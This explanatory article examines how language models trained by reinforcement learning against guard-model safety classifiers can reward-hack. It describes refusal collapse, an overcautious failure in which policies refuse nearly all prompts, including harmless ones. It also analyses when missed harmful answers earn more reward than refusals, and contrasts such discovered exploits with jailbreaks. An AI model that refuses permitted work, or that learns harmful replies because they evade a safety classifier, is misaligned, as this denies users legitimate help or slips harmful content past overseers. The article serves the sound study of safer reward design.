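# Exploits of guard-model rewards found by language models in reinforcement learning

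## Guard models as a reward, and what counts as a discovered exploit

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes replies, a program scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the higher-scored replies more likely. One use is to train models not to help with harmful requests. People cannot read every reply in such a run. Each of the small runs in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) produced 76,800 of them. The score therefore often comes from a guard model, a classifier that labels a prompt or a reply safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The guard is usually a small language model itself. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and a reward computed from the guard's label for the policy's reply is a harm reward.

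Guards sometimes label harmful replies safe. Under a harm reward, such a reply can earn as much as a harmless one, and training can then make replies like it more common. This is a case of reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes as optimisation that moves probability towards outputs with a high measured reward but a worse result by the developers' real objective. A discovered exploit, the form specific to guards, is a kind of harmful reply that the guard labels safe and that becomes more common because training rewarded it.

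### What a guard model reads and returns

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built it by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to follow one kind of instruction. Its input has four parts: numbered and described categories of unsafe content, a statement of whether to judge the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required answer format. The first token of the output (a token is the unit of text that a language model produces) is either "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. The model computes a probability for each possible first token, so it also provides a score between 0 and 1, which a training program can use instead of the label. Meta's in-house red team, whose usual job is to attack the company's models, produced the labels for Llama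 Guard by annotating 13,997 prompts and replies.

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, classifies whether a prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply refuses. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) added the refusal label because a harmless reply may or may not be a refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), the reply is harmless whether the assistant explains the command or wrongly declines. GPT-4 labelled most of the model-written replies in the training data. On a sample of 500 items, its labels agreed with the majority of human annotators 95% of the time on refusal and 82% on whether a reply was harmful.

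The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard that adds a middle label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". The guard also returns a category and, for replies, whether the assistant refused. Developers can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The team used votes among larger Qwen models to label the unannotated part of a training set of 1.19 million samples. They noticed that the guard's verdicts on borderline items depended partly on the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in the training data.

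Guards also disagree with one another. On replies from the public SafeRLHF dataset, the Qwen Team measured F1 scores of 45.2 for Llama Guard 3, 64.2 for WildGuard and 70.5 for the largest Qwen3Guard in strict mode. F1 combines missed harm and false alarms into one figure, with 100 as a perfect score. Some of that spread is error, and some comes from differences in what the guards' guidelines count as harmful. A policy trained against one of these guards is therefore also trained against that guard's guidelines, annotators and sampling choices.

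### One training step

The runs of Lee and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this purpose. At each step the program draws 32 prompts and samples 8 replies to each from the current policy. The guard scores the replies to harmful prompts. The program then compares each reply with the other seven in its group, by a formula that *MrGuard* (2025) gives in compact form for a different use, the training of a guard:

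A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of reply i, and A_i is its advantage. The update raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain by changing a reply's probability; Lee and colleagues set the limit at 20% in either direction.

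Suppose that the reward is 1 for a reply labelled safe and 0 for a reply labelled unsafe, and that six of the eight replies pass. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing reply has an advantage of +0.58 and each failing one −1.73. If one of the six passing replies is harmful, its advantage is also +0.58, because it received the same reward as the five harmless ones. Now suppose that seven replies fail and the only one that passes is a harmful reply that the guard labelled safe. Its advantage is +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, so training can amplify an exploit that the policy at first produced only by accident.

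When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In Lee and colleagues' runs on Llama-3.1-8B, this happened in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts when the reward was a yes-or-no verdict, and in 70–75% when it was the guard's probability. The Qwen Team, who used a related algorithm, sampled eight replies to each prompt in advance and dropped the prompts whose replies were all safe or all unsafe.

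The KL penalty is the remaining part of the step. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, in this case the policy's distribution over replies from that of its starting model. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the reply, π_θ the policy, π_ref the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. The divergence is the average, over replies that the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more likely each reply has become. Text that the starting model almost never wrote is therefore expensive, and familiar text is cheap. Lee and colleagues mostly used a small weight, β = 0.001, and at the end of those runs the median divergence per token lay between 0.27 and 0.40. With β = 0.01 and a lower learning rate it was 0.06.

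The penalized objective has a well-known exact solution, in which the probability of each reply is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With a reward of 1 or 0, the probability of every reply that passes the guard is multiplied by the same factor, so the harmful and harmless replies that pass keep the proportions they had in the starting model. If the starting model answers some prompt with flagged replies 20% of the time, harmless ones 78% and undetected harmful ones 2%, then removing the flagged replies leaves undetected harm at 2 parts in 80, or 2.5%. This share rises slightly even though training does not favour harmful replies over harmless ones. Real runs learn from limited samples and stop short of the exact solution, so the proportions can drift in either direction. Growth well beyond this baseline would suggest that training has moved towards the undetected harmful replies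 in particular.

So the penalty discourages strange outputs but does little to prevent harmful replies in ordinary prose that the starting model already wrote occasionally. A KL penalty may do more when used differently. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used one to preserve a model's behaviour under a reference persona. In reinforcement learning without a harm reward, this cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and kept the gains in accuracy.

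### The guard's verdict against human judgement

Setting the guard's label beside the judgement of people gives four outcomes.

| | People judge the reply harmful | People judge the reply harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard labels it unsafe** | Correct flag: low reward | False alarm: low reward for an acceptable reply |
| **Guard labels it safe** | Miss: high reward for a harmful reply | Correct pass: high reward |

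False alarms do damage of their own, because they push the policy away from acceptable answers. Misses are the only source of discovered exploits.

Guard models miss some harmful replies even before reinforcement learning begins. Lee and colleagues tested three classifiers on 267 replies that people had labelled harmful. The classifiers were Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Jev, a commercial classifier that returns only the probability of a label. They set aside the 19.4% of verdicts on which each classifier was least confident, since their design would send those to a stronger model. Among the remaining verdicts, Jev passed 30 of the harmful replies, Llama Guard 3 passed 29 and WildGuard passed 33, or between 10.9% and 12.4% of the 267. These misses, which a policy could exploit for reward, far outnumbered confident false alarms, which would lower its reward. Jev raised no confident false alarms,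 Llama Guard 3 raised four and WildGuard raised one.

The miss rate is the share of replies in the table's harmful column that the guard labels safe. That column shrinks during training, so the miss rate can rise even as misses become rarer. In the main Llama run of Lee and colleagues, which used Jev's probability as the reward, an outside judge (a model that scores the policy but plays no part in its reward) identified the harmful replies. The share of them that Jev confidently passed rose from 14.3% in the first 50 steps to 18.1% in the second half of the run. On its own, this rise would have suggested that the policy was learning to evade the guard. But as a share of all replies to harmful prompts, these misses fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. The miss rate rose because training removed the harm that Jev could detect faster than the harm that it could not.

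### Three conditions, tried on four cases

A reply counts as a discovered exploit if the guard passes it, people judge it harmful, and training made replies of that kind more frequent. Frequency here means their share of all replies to comparable prompts, not their share of the harmful replies that remain after training.

The definition is in one respect looser than the usual notion of reward hacking, because a discovered exploit can exist in a policy that has become safer overall. Wang and colleagues cite a formal account in which hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev's probability with a yes-or-no verdict, the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench benchmark fell from 28.7% for the starting model to about 16–17%, but the number of harmful replies that Jev passed rose.

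Misses that were present before training don't meet the third condition unless they become more common during it. Every policy starts with some, and a guard that overlooks them has a defect worth knowing about. In all 11 runs in which Lee and colleagues used Jev's probability as the reward, the main outside judge found fewer misses per harmful prompt at the end than in the first 50 steps. The fall was statistically significant in seven of those runs. The misses that remained at the end were mostly left over from the start.

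A blanket refusal usually fails the second condition because it seldom harms anyone. The guard passes it, and training can make it more frequent. When the Qwen Team based the reward on the guard's verdict alone, the resulting policy refused nearly everything. Such a policy is useless to users and is reward hacking in the wide sense. An exception arises under the guidelines of Inan and colleagues. When a person expresses an intent to harm themselves, those guidelines count any reply without links to appropriate health resources as a violation, even a wholly supportive one. A bare refusal would then be harmful by the guard's own rules, and it would qualify as a discovered exploit if the guard passed it and training made it more frequent.

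The central case of a discovered exploit is a miss that becomes more common during training. In the two runs with the yes-or-no reward, the misses that the outside judge found rose from 2.41% to 3.93% and from 2.00% to 3.74% of replies to harmful prompts. The guard passed these replies and they became more frequent, but no people labelled replies from these runs to confirm the misses. This matters because people did check two runs with the probability reward in the same study, and they found that the outside judge had overstated the level of confident misses seven- to ninefold. The yes-or-no runs are therefore strong but unconfirmed candidates for a discovered exploit.

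This difficulty disappears in subjects with a known right answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school-level mathematics problems against fixed language-model judges that saw no answer key. The judges accepted more and more answers, yet accuracy on held-out problems did not improve by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. Wrong answers to such problems can be identified without a panel of annotators, but there is no answer key for harm.

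Annotators often disagree about whether a reply is harmful, which makes such replies hard to classify. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Three annotators judged each reply in the WildGuard test set, and Rao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.50 for harm in replies, which they call moderate. They took the majority label and removed items on which no two annotators agreed. The two annotators in *Jev-as-a-Reward* reached only 0.21. They judged 60 replies that Jev confidently passed and the outside judge flagged, and the share that counts as harmful depends on the rule for settling disagreements. It is 13.3% under the paper's rule, which gives one designated annotator the deciding vote, 33.3% if a harmful label from either annotator is enough, and zero if both must label the reply harmful.

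No definition can settle such cases, but it can require researchers to choose a rule for judging them before counting, and to apply the same rule to replies from before and after training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, lists this rule among the things that a defensible report of reward hacking must state, along with the number of independent runs and whether the behaviour persists once developers close the loophole. Contested replies are best counted separately. If they become more common during training, the policy has moved towards the boundary of what people accept, which is a weaker finding than a discovered exploit but still worth reporting.

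### How discovered exploits differ from jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that a person or program writes to make a model produce what it was trained to withhold. Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with discovered exploits because both can end in harmful text that a guard passes.

In a jailbreak, someone deliberately searches for a prompt that works, while the target model's weights stay fixed. Rao and colleagues assembled adversarial prompts for WildGuard from tactics found in real users' conversations. A discovered exploit can arise without anyone wanting it, as the optimiser samples replies to prompts that the developers chose and updates the model's weights. The Qwen Team's guard reflects the same distinction in its categories, with a "jailbreak" label for prompts but not for replies.

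The feedback differs too. A person who writes jailbreaks can read the reply and tell whether it is what they wanted, while a policy in training has only a number from a guard that may be wrong to indicate whether its reply was harmful. Some automated attacks fall between these cases. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a prompt-writing program trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward is highest when Qwen3Guard judges another model's reply "unsafe", which is the opposite of the verdict that a harm reward favours. This program can also hack its reward, by drawing out replies that the guard flags even though they have drifted from the intended request.

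Some automated jailbreak methods produce unreadable strings of characters that the target model still responds to. The text of a discovered exploit is more constrained. The KL penalty discourages text that is far from the starting model's ordinary prose, and the second condition requires that people can recognise the content as harmful. A weak KL penalty allows the text to move further from ordinary prose.

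The largest difference for users is that a discovered exploit stays in the model's weights, whereas a jailbreak works only when somebody sends it. A person who asks a harmful question in plain words may therefore receive the exploit in reply. A system prompt (a standing instruction from the operator) may not remove it either. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on examples until it accepted every harmful request in their test. When they added a system prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2% of the requests, while the model before fine-tuning accepted none under the same prompt. Because they didn't use reinforcement learning, the result supports the general point that changes to the weights can persist despite an instruction, but it doesn't show how often a guard's errors lead to such a state.

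### Guard audits and training evidence

There are two grades of evidence for these exploits. One is the guard audit, in which researchers give texts to a guard and count its errors without training a policy. For example, in *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences before or after 600 existing replies, half of them harmful and half refusals, and left the replies themselves unchanged. Eight automatic judges labelled both versions. The study compared how often a judge's verdict changed between versions (a flip) with a noise floor, the rate at which a judge contradicts itself on identical input. Llama Guard 4 flipped on up to about one in eight harmful replies, while a second guard's verdicts hardly changed.

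An audit of this kind shows that an exploit is available, meaning that some harmful text would earn the reward. However, training can only reinforce what the policy writes, and the researchers wrote the added sentences themselves. For judges that grade answers to problems, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates how often an exploit would be rewarded by multiplying how often the policy produces a certain kind of answer by how often the judge accepts it. If those rates are 4% and 10%, a step of 256 replies, the size that Lee and colleagues used, yields about one undeserved reward, or roughly 300 in a run of 300 steps. A deliberately weakened judge in the study was exploited at about that scale. For another judge, the estimate stayed below 0.17 rewarded replies per step, and the authors did not think it worth training against. One of the judges they audited accepted a single punctuation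 mark as the answer to 84.7% of problems, but a policy that never gives such an answer earns no reward from this defect.

An audit can also miss an exploit, since the optimiser may reach a kind of reply that no researcher thought to test. *Jev-as-a-Reward* shows how little an audit can predict about the effect of training. Before training, Jev and WildGuard had nearly the same rate of confident misses, 11.2% and 12.4%. Passed harm fell when the reward was Jev's probability but rose when it was Jev's yes-or-no answer, though the same audit applied to both. When the reward was WildGuard's probability, one outside judge found that passed harm rose in both runs, significantly in one, while a second saw no change.

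Training evidence compares a policy's outputs before and after it is trained against a classifier, as judged by people or an outside model. The outside model must differ from the guard that gave the reward, because a guard cannot detect its own misses. For that reason, the Qwen Team scored their trained policy with WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model instead of Qwen3Guard. But a different model can still share the guard's errors. Of the 30 harmful replies that Jev confidently passed in the audit, WildGuard also missed 16 and Llama Guard 3 missed 15. If Jev's and Llama Guard 3's errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three. When the guard and the outside model both miss an exploit, it can spread undetected, and only people can find it.

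Few training studies include that human check, and no published study appears to have trained a policy on a Llama Guard verdict and had people label the replies that passed. The WildGuard runs of Lee and colleagues come closest in method, but they had no human labels. Lee and colleagues did have people audit 200 replies from the last 50 steps of two Jev runs. That audit can show the level of undetected harm at the end of training, but not whether training raised it.

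## What the reward pays for

A guard model labels a refusal safe almost regardless of the prompt, so a policy trained only on a harm reward mostly learns to refuse. To keep the model usable, developers add a second term that gives answering a higher reward than refusing. With this term, a harmful answer that the guard misses also gets a higher reward than a refusal.

### Refusal collapse

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* of October 2025 contains the clearest example. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. All the training prompts were harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, and some of them disguised the request. Once the team had dropped the prompts that gave no learning signal, 13,700 samples remained for training with reasoning and 6,700 for training without it. The guard-only reward was

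r = 1 if the guard labels both the reasoning and the final output "safe"
r = 0 otherwise

A reply that the guard labelled "controversial" thus earned nothing, just like an "unsafe" one.

The team tested the policy on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from the same dataset and used WildGuard to count refusals. The refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% without reasoning and from 6.5% to 95.2% with reasoning. WildGuard classified 100% of the replies as safe in both modes. If the single refusal rate given for each mode covers all 2,210 prompts, refusing every harmful prompt would produce a rate of only 90.5%, so the policy without reasoning must also have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts.

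The damage was much smaller on other kinds of prompt. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, the policy scored 19.1% without reasoning before training and 19.5% after. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, fell from 9.5% to 8.5%. The policy had learned to refuse prompts that resembled its training set but kept most of its other abilities.

Under the guard-only reward, a model has little or nothing to gain by answering instead of refusing. Let f be the share of harmless answers that the guard flags and m the share of harmful answers that it passes. A harmless answer earns 1 − f on average, a harmful answer earns m, and a refusal earns very nearly 1. Neither 1 − f nor m can exceed 1, and the more false alarms the guard raises, the larger the advantage of refusing over giving a harmless answer.

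The runs of Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that false alarms in the reward increase unnecessary refusals. In one design, when Jev's probability for a reply fell in an uncertain range, they sent the reply to a general-purpose model, GPT-4o-mini. In an audit, GPT-4o-mini flagged 58.1% of the harmless replies in that range. When its verdicts were part of the reward for Llama-3.1-8B, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of unnecessary refusal, rose from 28.7% to 49.7% in one run and 39.3% in the other. When the reward used Jev's probability alone, refusals fell to 25.6% and 15.7%.

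Guards may also react to the wording of a refusal itself, a weakness that *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) calls the refusal-cue shortcut. Whatever the cause, refusals can come to make up most of the replies that pass. At the end of two of Lee and colleagues' runs, 94.5% of the replies that both Jev and an outside judge called safe were refusals. Developers want models to refuse harmful prompts, but the habit becomes a collapse when it spreads to prompts that deserved an answer.

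Other groups had the same problem. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes early training runs that used only harmful prompts. The reward soon levelled off and the replies became much shorter, whereas in mathematics longer outputs tend to accompany better performance. To fix this, the group added harmless prompts with a separate helpfulness reward. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, used such a mixture for the same reason, "to prevent collapse into strict refusals".

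Including harmless prompts in training weakens the incentive to refuse but doesn't remove it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training with one harmless prompt for every five harmful ones and a judge that scores the replies to both. During reinforcement learning, the model still tended to get better at refusing harmful requests and worse at complying with harmless ones. A later training stage reversed this trend.

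Excessive caution can also occur when the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) lists it as a form of reward hacking and says that performance improves at first, but continued training can then produce redundant or overcautious replies.

Kim and Kumar's experiment also shows that a policy can keep increasing a rewarded behaviour after it has stopped serving its purpose. They suspected that safety-trained models refuse too often because their reasoning only confirms a decision already made. They therefore rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model both for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. They capped the reward for harmful reasoning at 0.3 to discourage excess. In their first version, which applied the combined reward to the whole output, the safety of the final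 answers levelled off early, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful. This spread to harmless prompts, where it made the answers less helpful. Kim and Kumar then applied the reasoning reward only to the reasoning and the answer reward only to the answer.

### A reward for confident verdicts

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, also trained policies on a guard's output alone, and three of their four models avoided collapse. Their reward was

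r = |t − 0.5|

where t is the probability of "unsafe" according to Llama Guard 2. The reward is highest when the guard is confident, in either direction. Some illustrative scores show how this differs from the Qwen Team's formula.

| Reply | t | Qwen Team's guard-only reward | Ball and Haupt's guard-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.01 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Harmless answer | 0.01 | 1 | 0.49 |
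| Borderline answer ("controversial") | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Openly harmful answer | 0.99 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Harmful answer that the guard misses | 0.01 | 1 | 0.49 |

Ball and Haupt rewarded openly harmful answers because they had in mind a model that runs behind a filter. The guard blocks every reply with t of at least 0.5 and the user sees only a refusal, so an openly harmful answer does little damage. Replies near the cutoff cause more trouble, since a small error can block a good answer or release a bad one.

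Their theorem assumes that blocking a reply becomes no less useful as t rises, that releasing it becomes no more useful, and that the developers have placed the cutoff where the two are equally useful. The filter releases replies below the cutoff and blocks them above it, so the value of its decision cannot rise as t approaches the cutoff from below and cannot fall as t increases beyond it. The system is therefore least useful at the cutoff, which is why the reward grows with distance from it.

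Ball and Haupt's reward gives a policy less reason to refuse than the Qwen Team's does. Under the Qwen Team's formula, a policy that openly complies with a harmful request gets no reward until its replies become safe, and refusing is the easiest way to make them safe. Under Ball and Haupt's formula, the same policy already gets close to the maximum reward. The training prompts also differed. Of Ball and Haupt's 7,880 prompts, 3,000 were ordinary instructions. Refusing could hardly raise the reward on these, because at least 99% of the starting models' replies to ordinary instructions already had a t below 0.1 or above 0.9.

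GPT-4.1 scored the filtered outputs for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. On harmless prompts, the guard-only reward raised the average score by 0.04 to 0.06 points in the three larger models (7 to 14 billion parameters). On jailbreak prompts, the average rose by 0.06 to 0.10 points in all four models, though not every rise was statistically significant. On plainly harmful requests, the average fell in all four.

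The fourth model, with half a billion parameters, collapsed into refusing almost every prompt, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts dropped from 3.14 to 1.24. Ball and Haupt attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Their reward allows it because a refusal earns as much as a good answer. This was also true on the 3,000 harmless prompts, so they couldn't prevent the collapse.

The same small model's results cast doubt on the helpfulness gains for jailbreak prompts. Its helpfulness score on these prompts rose from 1.40 to 1.50 even as it learned to refuse nearly everything. A blocked reply automatically gets the lowest score, 1, while a refusal that teaches the user something about safety gets 2. Scores can therefore rise when politer refusals that pass the filter replace blocked replies.

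The gains also depended on the guard and on the model that scored the results. The helpfulness of the 7-billion-parameter policy fell by 0.89 points with one smaller guard and by 0.31 with another. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the scorer, helpfulness fell in the three smaller models and rose only in the largest. Each configuration had only one training run. The results show that a guard-only reward does not always lead to collapse, but they are weaker evidence that it makes a model more helpful.

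The last row of the table shows a more serious problem with this reward. A harmful answer that the guard confidently passes earns nearly the maximum, and the filter doesn't stop it. The theorem doesn't cover this case. Ball and Haupt justify its conditions by assuming that a higher t never means a lower chance of harm, and an exploit violates that assumption by producing harmful replies with a very low t. They acknowledge that their method could increase the kinds of harm that the guard confidently judges safe.

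### Adding a helpfulness score

The Qwen Team's answer to refusal collapse was a hybrid reward. It uses a helpfulness score h from a separate model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

r = min(−10, h) if the guard labels the reasoning or the output unsafe
r = min(−5, h) if the guard labels the output a refusal
r = h otherwise

A flagged reply scores at most −10, and a refusal at most −5. Any other reply receives its full helpfulness score. Refusing still scores better than being flagged, but the policy can now score higher by finding an answer that avoids both labels.

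The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these results, in per cent:

| Policy | Refusal rate | Judged safe by WildGuard | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, before training | 12.9 | 64.7 | 9.5 |
| Without reasoning, guard-only reward | 96.6 | 100.0 | 8.5 |
| Without reasoning, hybrid reward | 5.3 | 98.1 | 10.7 |
| With reasoning, before training | 6.5 | 59.0 | 13.7 |
| With reasoning, guard-only reward | 95.2 | 100.0 | 11.7 |
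| With reasoning, hybrid reward | 6.2 | 97.4 | 16.6 |

The hybrid policies refused less often than the starting model, yet WildGuard classified far more of their replies as safe. The other outside judge, a large Qwen model, classified fewer as safe than WildGuard did, at 86.5% and 83.4%. With reasoning, however, the score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

A refusal rate of 5.3% is low for a test set in which nine-tenths of the prompts are harmful. If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the policy refused at most 117 of them and gave at least 94% of the harmful prompts a reply that WildGuard did not count as a refusal. Many of these replies may be what developers hope for, such as a warning with a harmless alternative. But misses can also occur among them, because the policy now gives harmful requests a substantive reply instead of declining.

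The guard's refusal label can also be wrong. When the Qwen Team tested the guard on human-labelled replies from the WildGuard test set, 83.3% of the replies it labelled as refusals were refusals according to the annotators. Under the hybrid formula, a cautious but useful answer can therefore score −5, which pushes the policy away from caution even when it is appropriate.

Penalizing refusals doesn't by itself make answers good. In most of their runs, Lee and colleagues scored replies to harmless prompts only by how unlikely they were to be refusals. The Llama policies trained this way on Jev's probability refused borderline prompts less often than before, but their ordinary answers got worse. When an outside judge compared their answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, the policies won only 22.7% and 34.1% of the comparisons in the two runs. Adding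 a helpfulness score to the reward for harmless prompts raised these win rates to 59.4% and 53.2%.

The helpfulness term only partly repaired a second policy, Qwen2.5-7B. It raised the win rate against the starting model from 16.8% to 44.1% in one case and from 19.7% to 46.5% in the other, still short of parity. The starting model refused 17.9% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. After training without the term, the refusal rate was 47.8% in the first case and 76.9% in the second. With the term, it was 70.2% and 26.6%. Lee and colleagues list excessive refusal of borderline prompts as an open problem.

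### When a harmful answer beats a refusal

Under the guard-only reward, a harmful answer can at most tie with a refusal. The hybrid reward changes this, and its formula shows by how much. Suppose that the guard misses a certain kind of harmful answer with probability m and that the helpfulness model gives such an answer the score h. The answer earns h when the guard misses it and −10 when the guard catches it, so its expected reward is

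m·h − 10(1 − m) = m(10 + h) − 10

A refusal earns −5. The harmful answer does better when m(10 + h) − 10 > −5, which gives

m > 5 / (10 + h)

For h = 2, a policy that chooses between refusing and this kind of harmful answer earns more reward from the harmful answer if the guard misses it more than 5/12 of the time, or about 42%.

If the policy can also write a safe, helpful answer that scores 1, the condition becomes m(10 + h) − 10 > 1, or m > 11/(10 + h). For h = 2, m must exceed 11/12, or about 0.92. The scores in these examples are illustrative and don't come from the Qwen Team's runs.

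| Helpfulness score of the harmful answer | Break-even m against a refusal | Break-even m against a safe answer scored 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | none |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The best protection against harmful answers in the table is a safe answer that is also helpful. If the policy can find one, a harmful answer must evade the guard almost every time to earn as much reward, unless it scores much higher for helpfulness. The danger is greater when a request leaves little room for a safe and useful reply, because the only alternative to a harmful answer is then a refusal.

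The classifiers that Lee and colleagues tested passed about 11–12% of harmful replies with high confidence, well below any break-even point in the table. But the miss rate can vary widely between kinds of harmful reply. Suppose the guard misses 5% of a common kind, which makes up 90% of harmful replies, and 70% of a rare kind, which makes up the other 10%. The overall miss rate is 11.5%. With h = 2, the common kind has an expected reward of −9.4, far worse than a refusal, while the rare kind has an expected reward of −1.6, better than a refusal. Training would discourage most harmful replies but still encourage the rare kind.

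Raising the penalty for flagged replies from −10 to −50 would raise the break-even point against a refusal from 0.42 to 0.87 for h = 2. But safe replies that the guard wrongly flags would also lose more reward. With a penalty of −10, a safe answer scored 1 earns more than a refusal on average as long as the guard wrongly flags it less than 55% of the time. With −50, the limit is about 12%. A harsher penalty would therefore bring back the pressure to refuse, and it would not deter a reply that the guard always misses.

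The helpfulness score is a proxy with its own errors. Miao and colleagues describe length bias, in which a reward model gives higher scores to longer outputs even when they are no more helpful. A long harmful answer could gain from this bias. Even without any error, a scorer that measures only helpfulness may score an answer that does exactly what the user asked above one that offers a safe alternative, so h may exceed the safe answer's score on harmful requests. Lee and colleagues avoided this by adding their helpfulness term only on harmless prompts.

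With a reward of 1 or 0, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective preserves the proportions of harmful and harmless replies among those that pass the guard. The hybrid reward can change these proportions because it also scores helpfulness. If a missed harmful answer scores 2 and a harmless answer scores 1, the probability of the harmful answer relative to the harmless one rises by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and 7.4 for β = 0.5. Training can then favour the harmful answer, even though the guard gives both the same label.

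### One miss in a group of eight

The break-even points describe average rewards, but group-relative training compares each reply with the others in its group. In a group of eight replies under the hybrid reward, with seven refusals at −5 and one miss at 2, the mean is −4.125 and the standard deviation is about 2.32. The normalised advantage is about −0.38 for each refusal and about 2.65 for the miss, so the update makes the miss more likely and the refusals less likely.

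Under the guard-only reward, the same eight replies would all score 1, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the miss. The hybrid reward, which fixes refusal collapse, also gives the miss its advantage in this group.

The size of the helpfulness score makes no difference here. When seven replies have the same reward and the eighth has a higher one, the normalisation gives the eighth an advantage of 2.65 whether the gap is 7 points or 0.7. If the guard catches the lone harmful answer and gives it −10, the answer's advantage is −2.65. In groups of this kind, training therefore favours the harmful answer on average when the guard misses it more than half the time, whatever its value of h. The threshold of 0.42 applies to expected reward, which the normalised update does not follow exactly.

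Safe answers in the group reduce the effect. If the eight replies are four refusals at −5, three safe answers at 1 and one miss at 2, the refusals each have an advantage of about −1.00, the safe answers +0.92 and the miss +1.23. The miss still has the largest advantage, but the three safe answers together receive more than twice as much reinforcement as the miss.

Normalisation may also help to explain why the form of the reward mattered in the runs of Lee and colleagues, where passed harm fell when the reward used Jev's probability and rose when it used Jev's yes-or-no verdict. In the groups that gave a signal early in the Llama runs, the rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.06 with the probability and 0.41 with the verdict. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference in scale, so even a small gap in probability can produce a large advantage. For example, if the guard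 gives seven refusals a 0.1% chance of harm and one missed answer 5%, the yes-or-no reward treats all eight as equal, but the probability reward gives the missed answer an advantage of −2.65. This would suppress most misses, though not those the guard rates as safe as a refusal. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

None of this can happen until the policy writes the miss. If a kind of miss has probability p in each reply, the chance that at least one appears in a group of eight is 1 − (1 − p)^8, which is about 7.7% for p = 0.01 and 0.8% for p = 0.001. Each run of Lee and colleagues sampled about 30,700 replies to harmful prompts. A miss that the starting model writes once in 1,000 such replies would appear about 31 times even if training did not make it more common, while one that it writes once in 100,000 would most likely never appear.

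The replies a policy samples therefore limit what it can exploit. After refusal collapse, a policy that refuses 97% of the time has few chances to produce a miss. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* recommends only light fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, to keep the samples diverse. Diverse samples help a policy find good answers to difficult prompts, but presumably help it find misses too.

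### Objectives that count only the worst replies

A developer who worries about rare disasters may prefer an objective based only on the lowest-scoring replies. A common one is conditional value at risk, the average score of the worst fraction of replies. It suits harms that the guard model detects, but a harmful reply that the guard model misses gets a high score and is left out of that average.

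For example, eight replies might include one harmful answer that the guard catches (with a hybrid score of −10), one refusal (−5), five safe answers (1 each) and one harmful answer that the guard misses (2). The objective is the average of the worst quarter of the scores, which here means the two lowest.

| Change to the eight replies | Two lowest scores | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10, −5 | −7.5 |
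| The miss becomes a safe answer | −10, −5 | −7.5 |
| The caught answer becomes a refusal | −5, −5 | −5 |
| The caught answer becomes a safe answer | −5, 1 | −2 |
| The caught answer becomes a second miss | −5, 1 | −2 |

Removing the miss leaves the objective unchanged, so training doesn't push the model to remove it. Turning the caught answer into a second miss improves the objective as much as turning it into a safe answer, and more than turning it into a refusal. Training also shifts probability from the replies in the worst quarter to other replies, which may include misses.

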